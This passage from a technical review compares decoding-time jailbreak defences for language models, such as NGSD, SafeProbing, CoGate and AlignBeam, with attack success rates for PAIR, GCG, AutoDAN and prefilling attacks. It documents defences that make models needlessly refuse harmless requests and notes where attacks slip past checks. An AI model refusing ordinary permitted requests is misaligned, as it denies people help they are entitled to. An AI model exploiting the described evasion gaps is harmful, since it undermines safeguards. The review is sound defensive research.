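| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 10% | 49.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SafeDecoding | 8% | 46.1% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SSD | 4% | 4.9% | 69.1% |
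| Llama 3.1 8B | NGSD | 2% | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 26% | 2.7% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | SafeDecoding | 16% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | SSD | 22% | 0.9% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | NGSD | 8% | 1.2% | 93.3% |

Vicuna gained the most from NGSD, which nearly matched SafeDecoding against PAIR and was the only one of the three defences that worked well against both kinds of attack. NGSD still cut Vicuna's correct answers on GSM8K by about a sixth, though SafeDecoding cut them by half.

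On Llama 3.1, NGSD's main benefit over SSD was in arithmetic, where NGSD lost 2.7 percentage points and SSD lost 12.4. Qwen3 had little room to improve because it already resisted most of the attacks, except PAIR.

Small differences on PAIR are weak evidence. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of 50 prompts, so NGSD and SafeDecoding would differ by only one request on Vicuna. NGSD's lead over SSD on Vicuna is also uncertain, because in the original SSD experiments only 10.3% of attacks with 20 prefilled tokens succeeded against Vicuna, about a third of the rate here.

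NGSD isn't always the best choice for a model with strong safety training. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Self-Reminder did as well as NGSD on PAIR and better on prefilled replies. With 40 prefilled tokens, no attacks succeeded against Self-Reminder, while 7.6% succeeded against NGSD.

The quality of ordinary answers fell somewhat. A judge model compared each system's answers to general instructions with SafeDecoding's. After a correction for length, it preferred undefended Llama 3.1's answers 63% of the time, NGSD's 57% and SSD's 37%. On Vicuna, the figures were 67%, 65% and 56%.

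### Is the running total a better gate?

Shen and colleagues argue that their accumulator detects risk better than a conventional moving average. To test this, they removed the rating, fixed α at 0.75 and tried each gate on Vicuna at three thresholds. Alongside PAIR, they used two attacks that search for adversarial prompts automatically, GCG and AutoDAN. These are the attack success rates:

| Gate | Threshold | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
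|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 1.0 | 96% | 72% | 94% |
| Moving average | 0.75 | 16% | 30% | 12% |
| Moving average | 0.5 | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Accumulator | 1.0 | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Accumulator | 0.75 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Accumulator | 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The accumulator looks far more robust, but the same threshold means different things for the two gates. Disagreement never exceeds 1, so a moving average of it can hardly ever reach a threshold of 1.0, and the first row is therefore close to Vicuna's undefended rates of 96%, 76% and 86%. The accumulator adds disagreement up, and its total can grow to as much as τ.

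A moving average with the same memory follows

m ← (1 − 1/τ) m + I/τ

Apart from the reset, m always equals v divided by τ, so if τ is 2, an accumulator with a threshold of 1.0 corresponds to a moving average with a threshold of 0.5. At these matched thresholds, PAIR attacks succeed 8% of the time against the accumulator and 14% against the moving average. GCG attacks succeed 4% and 0% of the time, respectively, and the two methods tie on AutoDAN. Most of the accumulator's apparent advantage may come from the difference in scale.

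The reset is a real difference because it prevents one burst of disagreement from keeping the gate open. This should affect utility more than safety. A fairer test would set the thresholds so that both gates intervene equally often, then compare attack success and accuracy.

In the same experiment, the accumulator with a threshold of 1.0 but no self-rating allowed 4%, 8% and 2% of the three attacks, while the complete method allowed 4%, 6% and 2%. On Vicuna, then, the self-rating was barely safer than a fixed weight of 0.75, so its value has to come from the lower weight it gives to harmless requests.

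### Did false refusals increase?

Shen and colleagues found that, with NGSD, the share of harmless FalseReject requests answered fully or safely in part fell from 79.2% to 65.0% for Vicuna and from 22.0% to 16.5% for Llama 3.1. This contradicts their conclusion that NGSD reduces unsafe output from both models "without increasing false rejection".

Qwen3 fared no better. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 60.0% to 45.1%, a loss of about a quarter, and the model had little safety to gain. SafeDecoding kept 49.9% on Qwen3. It also scored 49.9% on Vicuna, where NGSD did much better.

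NGSD also raised the share of wrong responses on *XSTest* compared with the undefended models, from 14.0% to 18.2% on Vicuna, from 15.6% to 21.8% on Llama 3.1 and from 13.6% to 15.8% on Qwen3. Wrong responses include both harmful compliance and needless refusal. If NGSD reduced harmful compliance here, as it did in the attack tests, needless refusals must have risen by more than these increases.

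The rating instructions may be partly responsible. They tell the base model to disregard claimed intent and educational purposes, and they list weapons, fraud and suicide as examples of high severity. Disregarding claimed purposes makes sense for adversarial prompts, where the purpose is often made up, but it also discounts genuine ones like the shop owner's. A request about suicide prevention could score high on severity alone, and the formula would then give the expert 90% of the weight.

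An overcautious expert could cause the same losses even if the ratings were accurate. Comparing the ratings on FalseReject with those on openly harmful requests would show which problem is larger. If the ratings are the cause, a developer could rewrite the instructions without retraining anything.

### Preserving refusals the model would already give

A program can also use the base model's judgement without a safety expert. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses refusals that disappear because of random sampling. At a temperature of 2, a model may answer a request that it would refuse under greedy decoding.

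Their method first generates a short greedy reply, the probe, and compares it after each token with a list of the model's refusal openings. As soon as the probe can no longer match any of them, the program discards it and samples a reply from the original prompt. If the probe is a refusal, the program completes and returns it. For all other prompts, the method leaves the distribution of replies unchanged.

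Across seven models and three test sets, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 2 kept 91.9% of the refusals made under greedy decoding, and refusal-gated decoding kept 98.3%. The benefit is larger when a user can ask repeatedly. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts a model refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with the gate.

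The probe takes little compute because most replies diverge from a refusal within a few tokens and the program reuses its computation for the prompt. Median response time for non-refusals rose by 2.2% to 4.3%. At least 98.1% of these prompts went to ordinary sampling, as intended.

Howard and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the base model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. It predicted refusals under greedy decoding with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time. The decision to refuse is therefore largely present before the model generates its first word. Using the classifier to skip the probe in clear cases cut the added time to at most 0.5%.

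This approach can't improve on the base model's own policy. If greedy decoding would answer a harmful request, the gate lets the request through, and if greedy decoding would refuse a harmless one, the gate preserves that mistake. A comparison with SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2 shows what each method trades away:

| Test set | Harmful prompts refused, SafeDecoding | Harmful prompts refused, refusal-gated | Harmless prompts answered, SafeDecoding | Harmless prompts answered, refusal-gated |
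|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| *XSTest* | 98.1% | 96.3% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

SafeDecoding refused more of the harmful prompts, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless ones on JailbreakBench. Its expert came from Llama 3, not 3.1, which may have worsened its results. The WildJailbreak prompts were plain requests without adversarial wording, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks designed to make a model comply even under greedy decoding.

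### Checking the reply as it develops

Even after an attack gets a model to start a harmful answer, the base model's predictions may still contain a detectable sign of risk. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that models sometimes write a harmful answer and then add a disclaimer. Their method, SafeProbing, measures the probability of such a disclaimer while the model is still writing the answer.

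The program picks 20% of the steps at random. At each one, it adds the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the reply and calculates the average negative log-probability per token of the continuation "illegal and unethical". A lower score means the continuation is more likely, which suggests more risk. If the score falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the program stops and returns a fixed refusal.

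The original base model writes the reply, and a lightly fine-tuned copy checks it. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples taught the copy to assign the disclaimer a high probability after harmful text and a low probability after harmless text. Like a safety expert, the copy is a second set of weights, but it never influences the choice of a token.

Across seven kinds of attack, the share of harmful requests that got a safe response rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral 7B. In the same tests, SafeDecoding reached only 32.7% and 19.3%. GSM8K accuracy didn't change on either model, and ratings of ordinary answers fell by about 1% or less, as one would expect from a method that either stops a reply or leaves it unchanged.

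Zhao and colleagues also tested the base models as their own checkers, without the fine-tuning. This table gives the average share of three attacks blocked and the number of needless refusals on *XSTest*:

| Checker | Score threshold | Qwen2.5: blocked | Qwen2.5: needless refusals | Mistral: blocked | Mistral: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 | 69.5% | 2 |
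| Base model | 1.5 | 84.7% | 15 | 80.4% | 4 |
| Base model | 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| Base model | 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 2.0 | 93.1% | 18 | 97.8% | 11 |

Like a larger guidance weight, a higher threshold blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. Fine-tuning improves the trade-off itself, since at a threshold of 2.0 it blocks more attacks and refuses fewer harmless requests on both models.

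Mistral's results are the most informative. It has weak safety training and seldom refuses these attacks, so preserving its greedy refusals would achieve little. Yet the untrained model's predictions caught 87.4% of them. A model that seldom refuses can still recognize harm, at least when the harmful text is already present and the model doesn't have to judge a disguised request.

Qwen2.5 blocked 96.0% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks when the program checked the reply during generation, but only 28.8% when it checked just the finished reply. A harmless ending can hide the signal. In one example, the score was below 0.25 during the harmful passages but rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about prevention.

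The method was less reliable against DRA, an attack that disguises the harmful request. It blocked 75% of these attacks on Llama 3.1, 69% on Qwen3 and 61% on GLM-4. Checking 20% of steps also made generation 48% slower on ordinary instructions. Checking 5% reduced the slowdown to 12%, and the share of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks blocked on Qwen2.5 fell only to 93.1%.

SafeProbing ends a suspicious reply instead of improving it, and Zhao and colleagues leave gentler interventions to future work. SafeProbing's score could, for example, set the guidance weight for a safety expert. NGSD sets its weight once, from the prompt alone, so an early misjudgement affects the whole reply. A weight updated by repeated checks could rise when harmful text appears and fall again after a false alarm.

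## What happens when the expert is weak, unsure or uses a different vocabulary?

Even if a good estimate of risk lets the program consult the safety expert at the right moments, the expert's predictions can be poor. Many experts are a tenth the size of the base model or smaller, and developers train them on narrow data, so their predictions at a difficult token may be little better than guesses. An expert from another model family also uses a different set of tokens, so the program can't simply match up the two models' probabilities.

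### Asking for help when the base model is unsure

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small chat model to supply words whenever a large untuned model is unsure how to continue. The untuned model was trained to continue text, but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. As with proxy tuning, the aim is to make it behave like a chat model, so safety is only part of the goal.

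Fei and colleagues first checked whether an untuned model's uncertainty can predict where its chat version would choose differently. In answers from chat models, they looked for positions where the chat model's preferred token was not among the untuned model's top three. At over 80% of these positions, the untuned model gave its own top token a probability below 0.5. Only 11% of all positions fell below that threshold, so a program could find most of the places where the models differ by running the chat model only at those positions.

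The method follows from this:

1. The base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, which was 0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests.
2. The chat model supplies the next whole word.
3. The base model continues from there.

The program gives the small model full control at the uncertain positions and none elsewhere, rather than mixing the models' probabilities. The models exchange text, so they don't need a shared vocabulary.

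In most tests, about 10% of the tokens came from the small model, and most of these were formatting or linking words. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 33.8 and the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 42.5. Together they scored 57.9, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter chat model (56.7). The method also worked when the two models came from different families. Gemma 2 27B alone solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems and the small Llama 2 chat model alone solved 25.5%, but together they solved 65.3%.

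A weak guide can, it seems, help a strong model if the guide supplies only what it is good at. Untuned models often do badly on these tests because they don't answer in a usable form. A phrase from the guide that starts a step-by-step solution lets the base model use abilities it already has. Fei and colleagues found that larger guides were no better than the smallest one, but larger base models improved the results substantially.

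GPT-4o also rated the guided models' answers to safety-related prompts as much safer than the untuned models' answers. But a model can be confident even when its reply is harmful. In the two-prompt example, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80, so the program would never use the chat model for the harmful request. An untuned model may often be uncertain at the start of a reply, but a chat model that complies with an adversarial prompt may not be. Fei and colleagues note that their method assumes the base model's confidence is well calibrated, and suggest also using information from the guide.

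### Why frequent intervention can be a warning

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that Nudging was much less dependable with newer models. The study used nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to form nine pairs, each with a small chat model guiding a larger untuned one. On some benchmarks, guidance helped one pair but made another perform worse than its base model alone.

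Pairs with a higher intervention rate tended to score lower. This correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks (GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest), and results were generally worse when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the small model also performs poorly where the base model is uncertain, and its bad suggestions make the base model uncertain more often as the text continues.

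The correlation doesn't prove this. Each benchmark has only nine pairs, which share three guides. One guide, Qwen3 1.7B, had high intervention rates throughout, so a single unsuitable model may explain much of the pattern. A bad match between guide and base model could also lower the score and raise the intervention rate without either causing the other.

Gan and colleagues did run one direct test, in which the program rejected all further guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%. If the interventions were doing harm, this should have helped. Instead, GSM8K accuracy fell for all four pairs tested:

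| Guide and base model | Nudging | Nudging with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 54% | 46% |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 59% | 55% |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 67% | 58% |

With only 100 problems per pair, the differences of two and four points could be chance. Still, the cap clearly removed useful guidance along with any bad guidance. The last row is odd because that pair's average intervention rate was only about 10%, well below the cap. Perhaps the cap acts too early. If the program recalculates the rate after each token, one guided token among the first six already puts the rate above 15%, and the cap then blocks further guidance in the opening of the reply, where it may matter most.

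A high intervention rate is therefore more useful as a sign that the model and expert are poorly matched than as something to limit. A developer can measure the rate on a small set of prompts before running a full evaluation.

### Weighting the guide by its confidence

Gan and colleagues' own remedy, BlendIn, replaces Nudging's all-or-nothing choice with the linear rule. When the base model's top probability is below 0.4, the program mixes the two distributions with the weight

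α = g / (b + g) + 0.1 × p_base(t)

Here b and g are the top probabilities of the base model and the guide, and t is the guide's most probable token. If b is 0.3, a guide with a top probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with a top probability of 0.1 gets 0.25. The last term adds a bonus when t is also likely under the base model. This bonus is always below 0.04, because the program mixes only when every token's probability under the base model is below 0.4.

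This formula reduces the influence of an unsure guide, but not of a confidently wrong one. Suppose the base model is unsure about a sum and gives the correct digit, 7, a probability of 0.35 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.25. The small model gives them 0.20 and 0.65, as before. The small model's weight is then 0.675, and the combined probabilities are 0.25 for 7 and 0.52 for 8, so the combination favours the wrong digit even though the base model alone favoured the right one.

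The evidence that BlendIn improves on Nudging is weak. Gan and colleagues report gains of up to 50%, but these come from samples of 100 items. The 50% gain was a rise from 10 correct responses to 15 on *XSTest*, and a 33% gain was a rise from three to four. On the full test sets, three representative pairs gained between 0% and 4%, and every gain was smaller than the 95% margin of error.

Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. For Llama guiding Gemma, Nudging scored 10% on the *XSTest* sample and 90% on the full set. Random sampling can't explain a gap that large, so the scoring probably changed. For Qwen guiding Llama, BlendIn scored 29% on GSM8K in the main results but 12% in a sensitivity test with the same default settings. A fixed weight of 0.5 scored 28% in that test, so the automatic weight may have lowered the score.

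Gan and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that accepted the guide's token only if it was among the base model's top candidates and the guide was more confident than the base model. GSM8K accuracy for a Gemma pair fell from 66% to 41%. Such a filter may reject the guide's most useful tokens, since a guide helps most when it picks a token outside the base model's top candidates.

### A rule that favours an unsure expert

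Work on secure programming examines the expert's confidence more closely. Code models learn from public code, some of which has security flaws, and can reproduce those flaws. *CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained a small expert on 710 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. This expert steers the base model towards safer code rather than towards refusal.

At each step, the expert draws a token x at random from its own distribution. The program keeps the token if

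p_base(x) / p_expert(x) > 0.3

and otherwise samples a token from the base model.

Li and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the expert is confident enough relative to the base model. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula does the opposite. If the expert draws a token that it gives a probability of 0.02 and the base model gives 0.01, the ratio is 0.5 and the program keeps the token, although it is unlikely under both models. If the expert gives a token 0.90 and the base model gives it 0.20, the ratio is 0.22 and the program rejects the token, although it is nearly certain under the expert and plausible under the base model.

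The ratio resembles the acceptance test in speculative decoding, where it makes good sense, because the aim there is to reproduce the large model's distribution. When the aim is to change that distribution, the same ratio blocks the expert's strongest preferences. Applied to the two-prompt example, the rule gives these results:

| Prompt | Token | Base model | Expert | Ratio | Expert's token kept? | Final probability |
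|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | Yes | 0.770 |
| Harmful | Here | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | Yes | 0.140 |
| Harmful | I | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.17 | No | 0.054 |
| Harmful | Sorry | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.07 | No | 0.036 |
| Arithmetic | 7 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | Yes | 0.200 |
| Arithmetic | 8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.31 | Yes | 0.650 |
| Arithmetic | other | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.150 |

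The probability of a refusal word falls from 10% to 9%, while the probability of the wrong digit rises from 20% to 65%. This is an extreme case. The program rejects a token only if the expert assigns it more than about 3.3 times the probability that the base model does, so a mild preference for a safer function call would pass.

An unsure expert causes the most trouble when the base model is unsure too. Hu and colleagues consider an expert that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, so its proposals are random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the program would keep any proposal that the base model gives a probability above 0.000006. Nearly all proposals fall below that threshold when the base model is confident, but many pass when it is unsure. Both models are likely to be unsure about code unlike anything in the expert's training data, which is also where developers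 most need reliable advice.

In the original experiments, CoSec nonetheless made code more secure. On the 2.7-billion-parameter model CodeGen, the share of valid programs that an automatic checker judged secure rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 10.1%. On DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, security rose from 71.7% to 74.9% and the first-attempt score fell from 43.7% to 38.5%. Li and colleagues also found that raising the threshold made code less secure but more often correct, much as lowering the guidance weight would.

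Results were erratic on types of flaw missing from the expert's training data. CodeGen's share of secure programs rose from 37% to 76% on one such type and fell from 70% to 48% on another.

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested CoSec on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains were limited, and security fell when the expert was much smaller than the base model. On unfamiliar types of flaw, guided models did about as well as unguided ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method depends heavily on the expert's capacity and how well it generalises. The acceptance rule may also be partly responsible for the weak results.

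### Letting the expert abstain

Hu and colleagues built their method, CoGate, on CoSec+, a later version of CoSec in which the expert first learns to imitate the base model's code and then trains on secure examples. They kept its acceptance rule but put a gate in front of it. The program consults the expert only when the expert's confidence exceeds a threshold, τ, and otherwise samples from the base model alone. They tried two measures of confidence:

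- **Top probability:** the probability of the expert's most likely token.
- **Normalised entropy:** 1 − H / log V, where H is the entropy of the expert's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The result is 1 when the expert is certain and 0 when it considers every token equally likely.

The same threshold is much stricter for top probability than for entropy. At a τ of 0.6, the top-probability gate opens only if a single token has more than 60% of the probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the entropy gate closes only when the expert's entropy is at least that of a choice among about 76 equally likely tokens. An expert that splits most of its probability evenly between two good options would usually fail the top-probability test and pass the entropy test.

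Raising the threshold τ reduces false accepts, in which an unreliable suggestion enters the program and can break the code or add a flaw. It also increases false rejects, in which the method discards a good suggestion and keeps the base model's less secure choice. The method is the same as CoSec+ when τ is near zero, and the base model writes almost everything when τ is near 1.

The gate fixes only half of the problem with the old rule. It can block a token with a probability of 0.02 when the distribution is flat, but a suggestion that passes the gate must still pass the ratio test. A token with a probability of 0.90 from the expert and 0.20 from the base model therefore still fails. In the two-prompt example, the expert's top probabilities are 0.55 and 0.65. A top-probability gate at 0.5 would open on both prompts and change nothing, and one at 0.6 would open only on the prompt where the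 expert makes an arithmetic mistake.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the expert's confidence predicts good advice. They took the beginnings of many programs written by StarCoder 7B and continued each in two ways. In one, the 1-billion-parameter expert could influence the next token, and in the other, the program had to use the base model's choice. They completed each version 25 times and counted the programs that were both correct and secure. Letting the expert act whenever its confidence passed a low threshold, such as 0.1, did more harm than good. Thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7 helped, and with thresholds above 0.9 the expert hardly ever acted. Because the compared programs started identically, this is stronger evidence about the effect of intervening than the correlation that Gan and colleagues found.

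The count of programs that are both correct and secure matters because a program can be secure and useless. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) warns that measuring security alone can create a false sense of security. CWEval, the main benchmark for CoGate, tests both properties of each program, in five programming languages and on types of flaw that the expert did not see in training. These are the chances that at least one of ten attempts is both correct and secure:

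| Base model | No guidance | CoSec+ | CoGate, top probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 27.5% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 33.1% |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.6% | 36.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| StarCoder 1B | 27.9% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| StarCoder 7B | 29.6% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.2% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.0% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 56.8% |

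The entropy gate beat CoSec+ on all six models, most clearly on Qwen. The gain would be smaller for a programmer who takes the first suggestion. With a single attempt, the entropy gate scored 19.8% on Qwen, compared with 16.4% for CoSec+, and 13.1% on StarCoder 7B, compared with 12.7%.

The entropy gate can also discard too much of the expert's guidance. On StarCoder 1B, it lowered the share of secure programs to 37.7%, compared with 56.4% under CoSec+ and 40.9% without guidance. The expert in this test was as large as the base model and had been trained on the kinds of flaws being tested, so there was less bad guidance to filter out.

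The entropy gate helps more when sampling is more random. On StarCoder 7B, it beat CoSec+ by less than one percentage point at a temperature of 0.4 and by about eight points at 1.0. A higher temperature flattens the expert's distribution, and without a gate the program accepts more of the resulting noise.

### Translating between vocabularies

CoSec and CoGate take the expert and the base model from the same family, so that both use the same tokens. But a company that has weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on medical or financial text may have no suitable expert from the same family. Nudging avoids the problem by exchanging whole words, and BlendIn mixes only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. AlignBeam, by Chawla and colleagues, translates the expert's probabilities.

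At each guided step, the program takes the expert's 50 most probable tokens, turns each one into text and looks up that text in the base model's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, the program mixes the two models' probabilities for it with the linear rule. If the base model needs several tokens for the same text (for example, "Un" and "fortunately" where the expert has "Unfortunately"), the program drops it by default. About 12% of the expert's tokens lack a single-token match when the models come from different families. After checking all 50 tokens, the program rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

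The candidate set is the expert's list, not the intersection or union of the two models' lists. Even at a guidance weight of zero, the expert's list would still determine which tokens can be chosen.

The translation takes place inside a longer procedure with three stages:

1. The program mixes the models' predictions for the first token and keeps the K most probable results as separate beginnings.
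2. It extends each beginning with mixed predictions until N steps are complete.
3. The base model finishes all K replies alone. A small judge model rates each one for harm from 1 to 5, and the program returns the safest.

The usual settings were six guided steps, three replies and an α of 0.5. Chawla and colleagues used one 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model as the expert for five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: a medical, a financial and a mathematical specialist and two untuned general models. Four of the five used a different vocabulary from the expert.

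On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% when measured by stock refusal phrases. When a judge model checked for harmful content instead, the share of safe responses rose less, from 66.5% to 97.2%, partly because the judge classified the untuned models' incoherent replies as safe.

AlignBeam raised the refusal rate far less on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, from 19.5% to 21.0%. These prompts spread a harmful request over several sentences. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small increase to harm that appears after the guided opening. The expert may also fail to recognise these requests as harmful, in which case guiding more steps would not help.

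### Where the extra refusals come from

With the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate on *XSTest* rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Chawla and colleagues call this over-refusal, but they measured it over all 450 prompts. Of these, 200 are unsafe, so a perfect system would refuse 44.4% of the total. The increase therefore includes both needless and correct refusals, in unknown proportions.

OR-Bench-Hard is a cleaner measure because all its prompts are meant to be harmless. Refusals there doubled, from 11.0% to 22.3%. To see what drives them, Chawla and colleagues varied the number of guided steps and the guidance weight separately:

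| Guided steps (N) | Weight (α) | AdvBench refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | *XSTest* refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 30.4% | 14.7% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 92.7% | 22.7% | 40.7% |
| 6 | 0.85 | 93.5% | 22.8% | 40.0% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 97.3% | 32.4% | 42.7% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 41.2% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 81.0% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 94.4% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 93.5% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

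The first three guided steps produce most of the protection and most of the extra refusals. Going from six steps to 20 is a poor trade-off because it adds about four points of protection on AdvBench but almost ten points of extra refusals on OR-Bench-Hard.

The weight had a different effect. Between an α of 0.10 and 0.75, refusals on AdvBench more than doubled, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard stayed between 17.8% and 20.2%. Without guidance, the rate in that experiment was 15.1%. This suggests that the level of over-refusal depends mainly on the expert's calibration, meaning how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. If so, turning down the weight costs a lot of safety and recovers few useful answers. *XSTest* refusals did follow the weight, but some of those must be correct refusals of unsafe prompts. (The table gives 24.4% for the same settings that produced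 40.0% in the main results. Three runs with different random seeds gave 40.0% to 45.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.)

Chawla and colleagues guided an untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with chat models of 7 and 0.5 billion parameters. With the smaller expert, the model refused 70.7% of a standard set of harmful requests, against 94.6% with the larger one, but it refused more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard (62.8% against 41.1%). A weak expert can therefore make a model both answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones, and no choice of weight would fix that. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration, not size, but the two experts differ in both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

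Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. It replaced the usual expert with its untuned version, which has had no safety training. Refusals on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose slightly, from 22.3% to 25.4%. Some of the over-refusal must therefore have another source. One possible source is the short safety instruction that the program gives the expert. Another is the choice among several replies, because a judge that checks only for harm gives a useful answer no advantage over a refusal.

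The judge doesn't seem to be the main cause, though. When Chawla and colleagues removed it, refusals rose from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest and from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench. Testing the untuned expert with and without the safety instruction would show how much the instruction contributes.

The reported loss of usefulness is very small. The mathematical specialist's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical specialist's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. But these tests used a single reply (K = 1) and a permissive instruction to the expert, while the main safety tests used three replies (K = 3) and a safety instruction. Developers can't choose settings this way for a deployed system, because they don't know in advance which requests will be harmless. The figures don't show what GSM8K accuracy would be under the settings that gave 91.5% on AdvBench.

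The results also depend on the base model. When the same 3-billion-parameter expert guided the untuned Llama 3.1 70B, refusals rose from 16.4% to 87.3% on AdvBench, which contains harmful prompts, and from 8.2% to 30.2% on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful. An expert can therefore transfer much of its caution to a model more than 20 times its size, including a tendency to refuse harmless prompts.

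If the base model already has good safety training, a weak expert can make it less safe. Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave safe responses to 99.8% of AdvBench requests on its own and 99.6% with guidance. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, guidance lowered the share of safe responses from 62.2% to 52.0%. They suggest that mixing in the expert's predictions disrupted how the larger model processed these longer requests.

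## Can the rate of unnecessary interventions be bounded?

A weak expert causes problems partly because it has to propose words and may choose them badly. A program can instead let the base model choose the words and use a second component only to score how safe each continuation is likely to be. This score also allows a mathematically guaranteed limit on how often guidance changes a response that would have been safe anyway.

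The score is an estimate of the value function, V. For a prompt and a partly written response, V is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model writes the rest. If there are 100 equally likely continuations and 90 of them lead to a safe response, V is 0.9. V at any point is therefore the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Computing V exactly would mean checking every possible continuation, so developers train a classifier to estimate it.

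### The best trade between safety and change

A program that always picked the token with the highest V would often replace a natural answer with a stilted one. It needs a price for moving away from the base model, and the usual price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new next-token distribution q, this is

KL(q ‖ p_base) = Σ q(t) log (q(t) / p_base(t))

This average log-ratio is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when q favours tokens that have very low probability under the base model.

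The program then looks for the q that maximises

λ Σ q(t) V(t) − KL(q ‖ p_base)

Here V(t) is the value after adding token t, and λ sets how much divergence a gain in expected safety is worth. Since λV(t) is the logarithm of exp(λV(t)), the two terms combine into one sum:

Σ q(t) log (p_base(t) exp(λV(t)) / q(t))

Let g be the distribution g(t) = p_base(t) exp(λV(t)) / Z, where Z is the total of the numerator over all tokens. The sum then equals log Z − KL(q ‖ g). Z doesn't depend on q, and KL divergence is never negative, so the sum is largest when q = g. This is the exponential rule, or Gibbs rule, and Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that it is the unique solution. It resembles the geometric rule for mixing two models, but uses a safety score instead of the expert's word probabilities.

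Ideally, the rule would weigh whole responses, but Z would then be a sum over every response the model could write. Working token by token makes the calculation feasible.

The table applies the rule to the harmful prompt from the earlier example, with invented values of V. The last column instead applies a filter that removes every token with V below 0.5.

| Token | Base model | V | Gibbs, λ = 2 | Gibbs, λ = 10 | Filter at 0.5 |
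|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.587 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Here | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0 |
| I | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.179 | 0.250 | 0.60 |
| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.161 | 0.747 | 0.40 |

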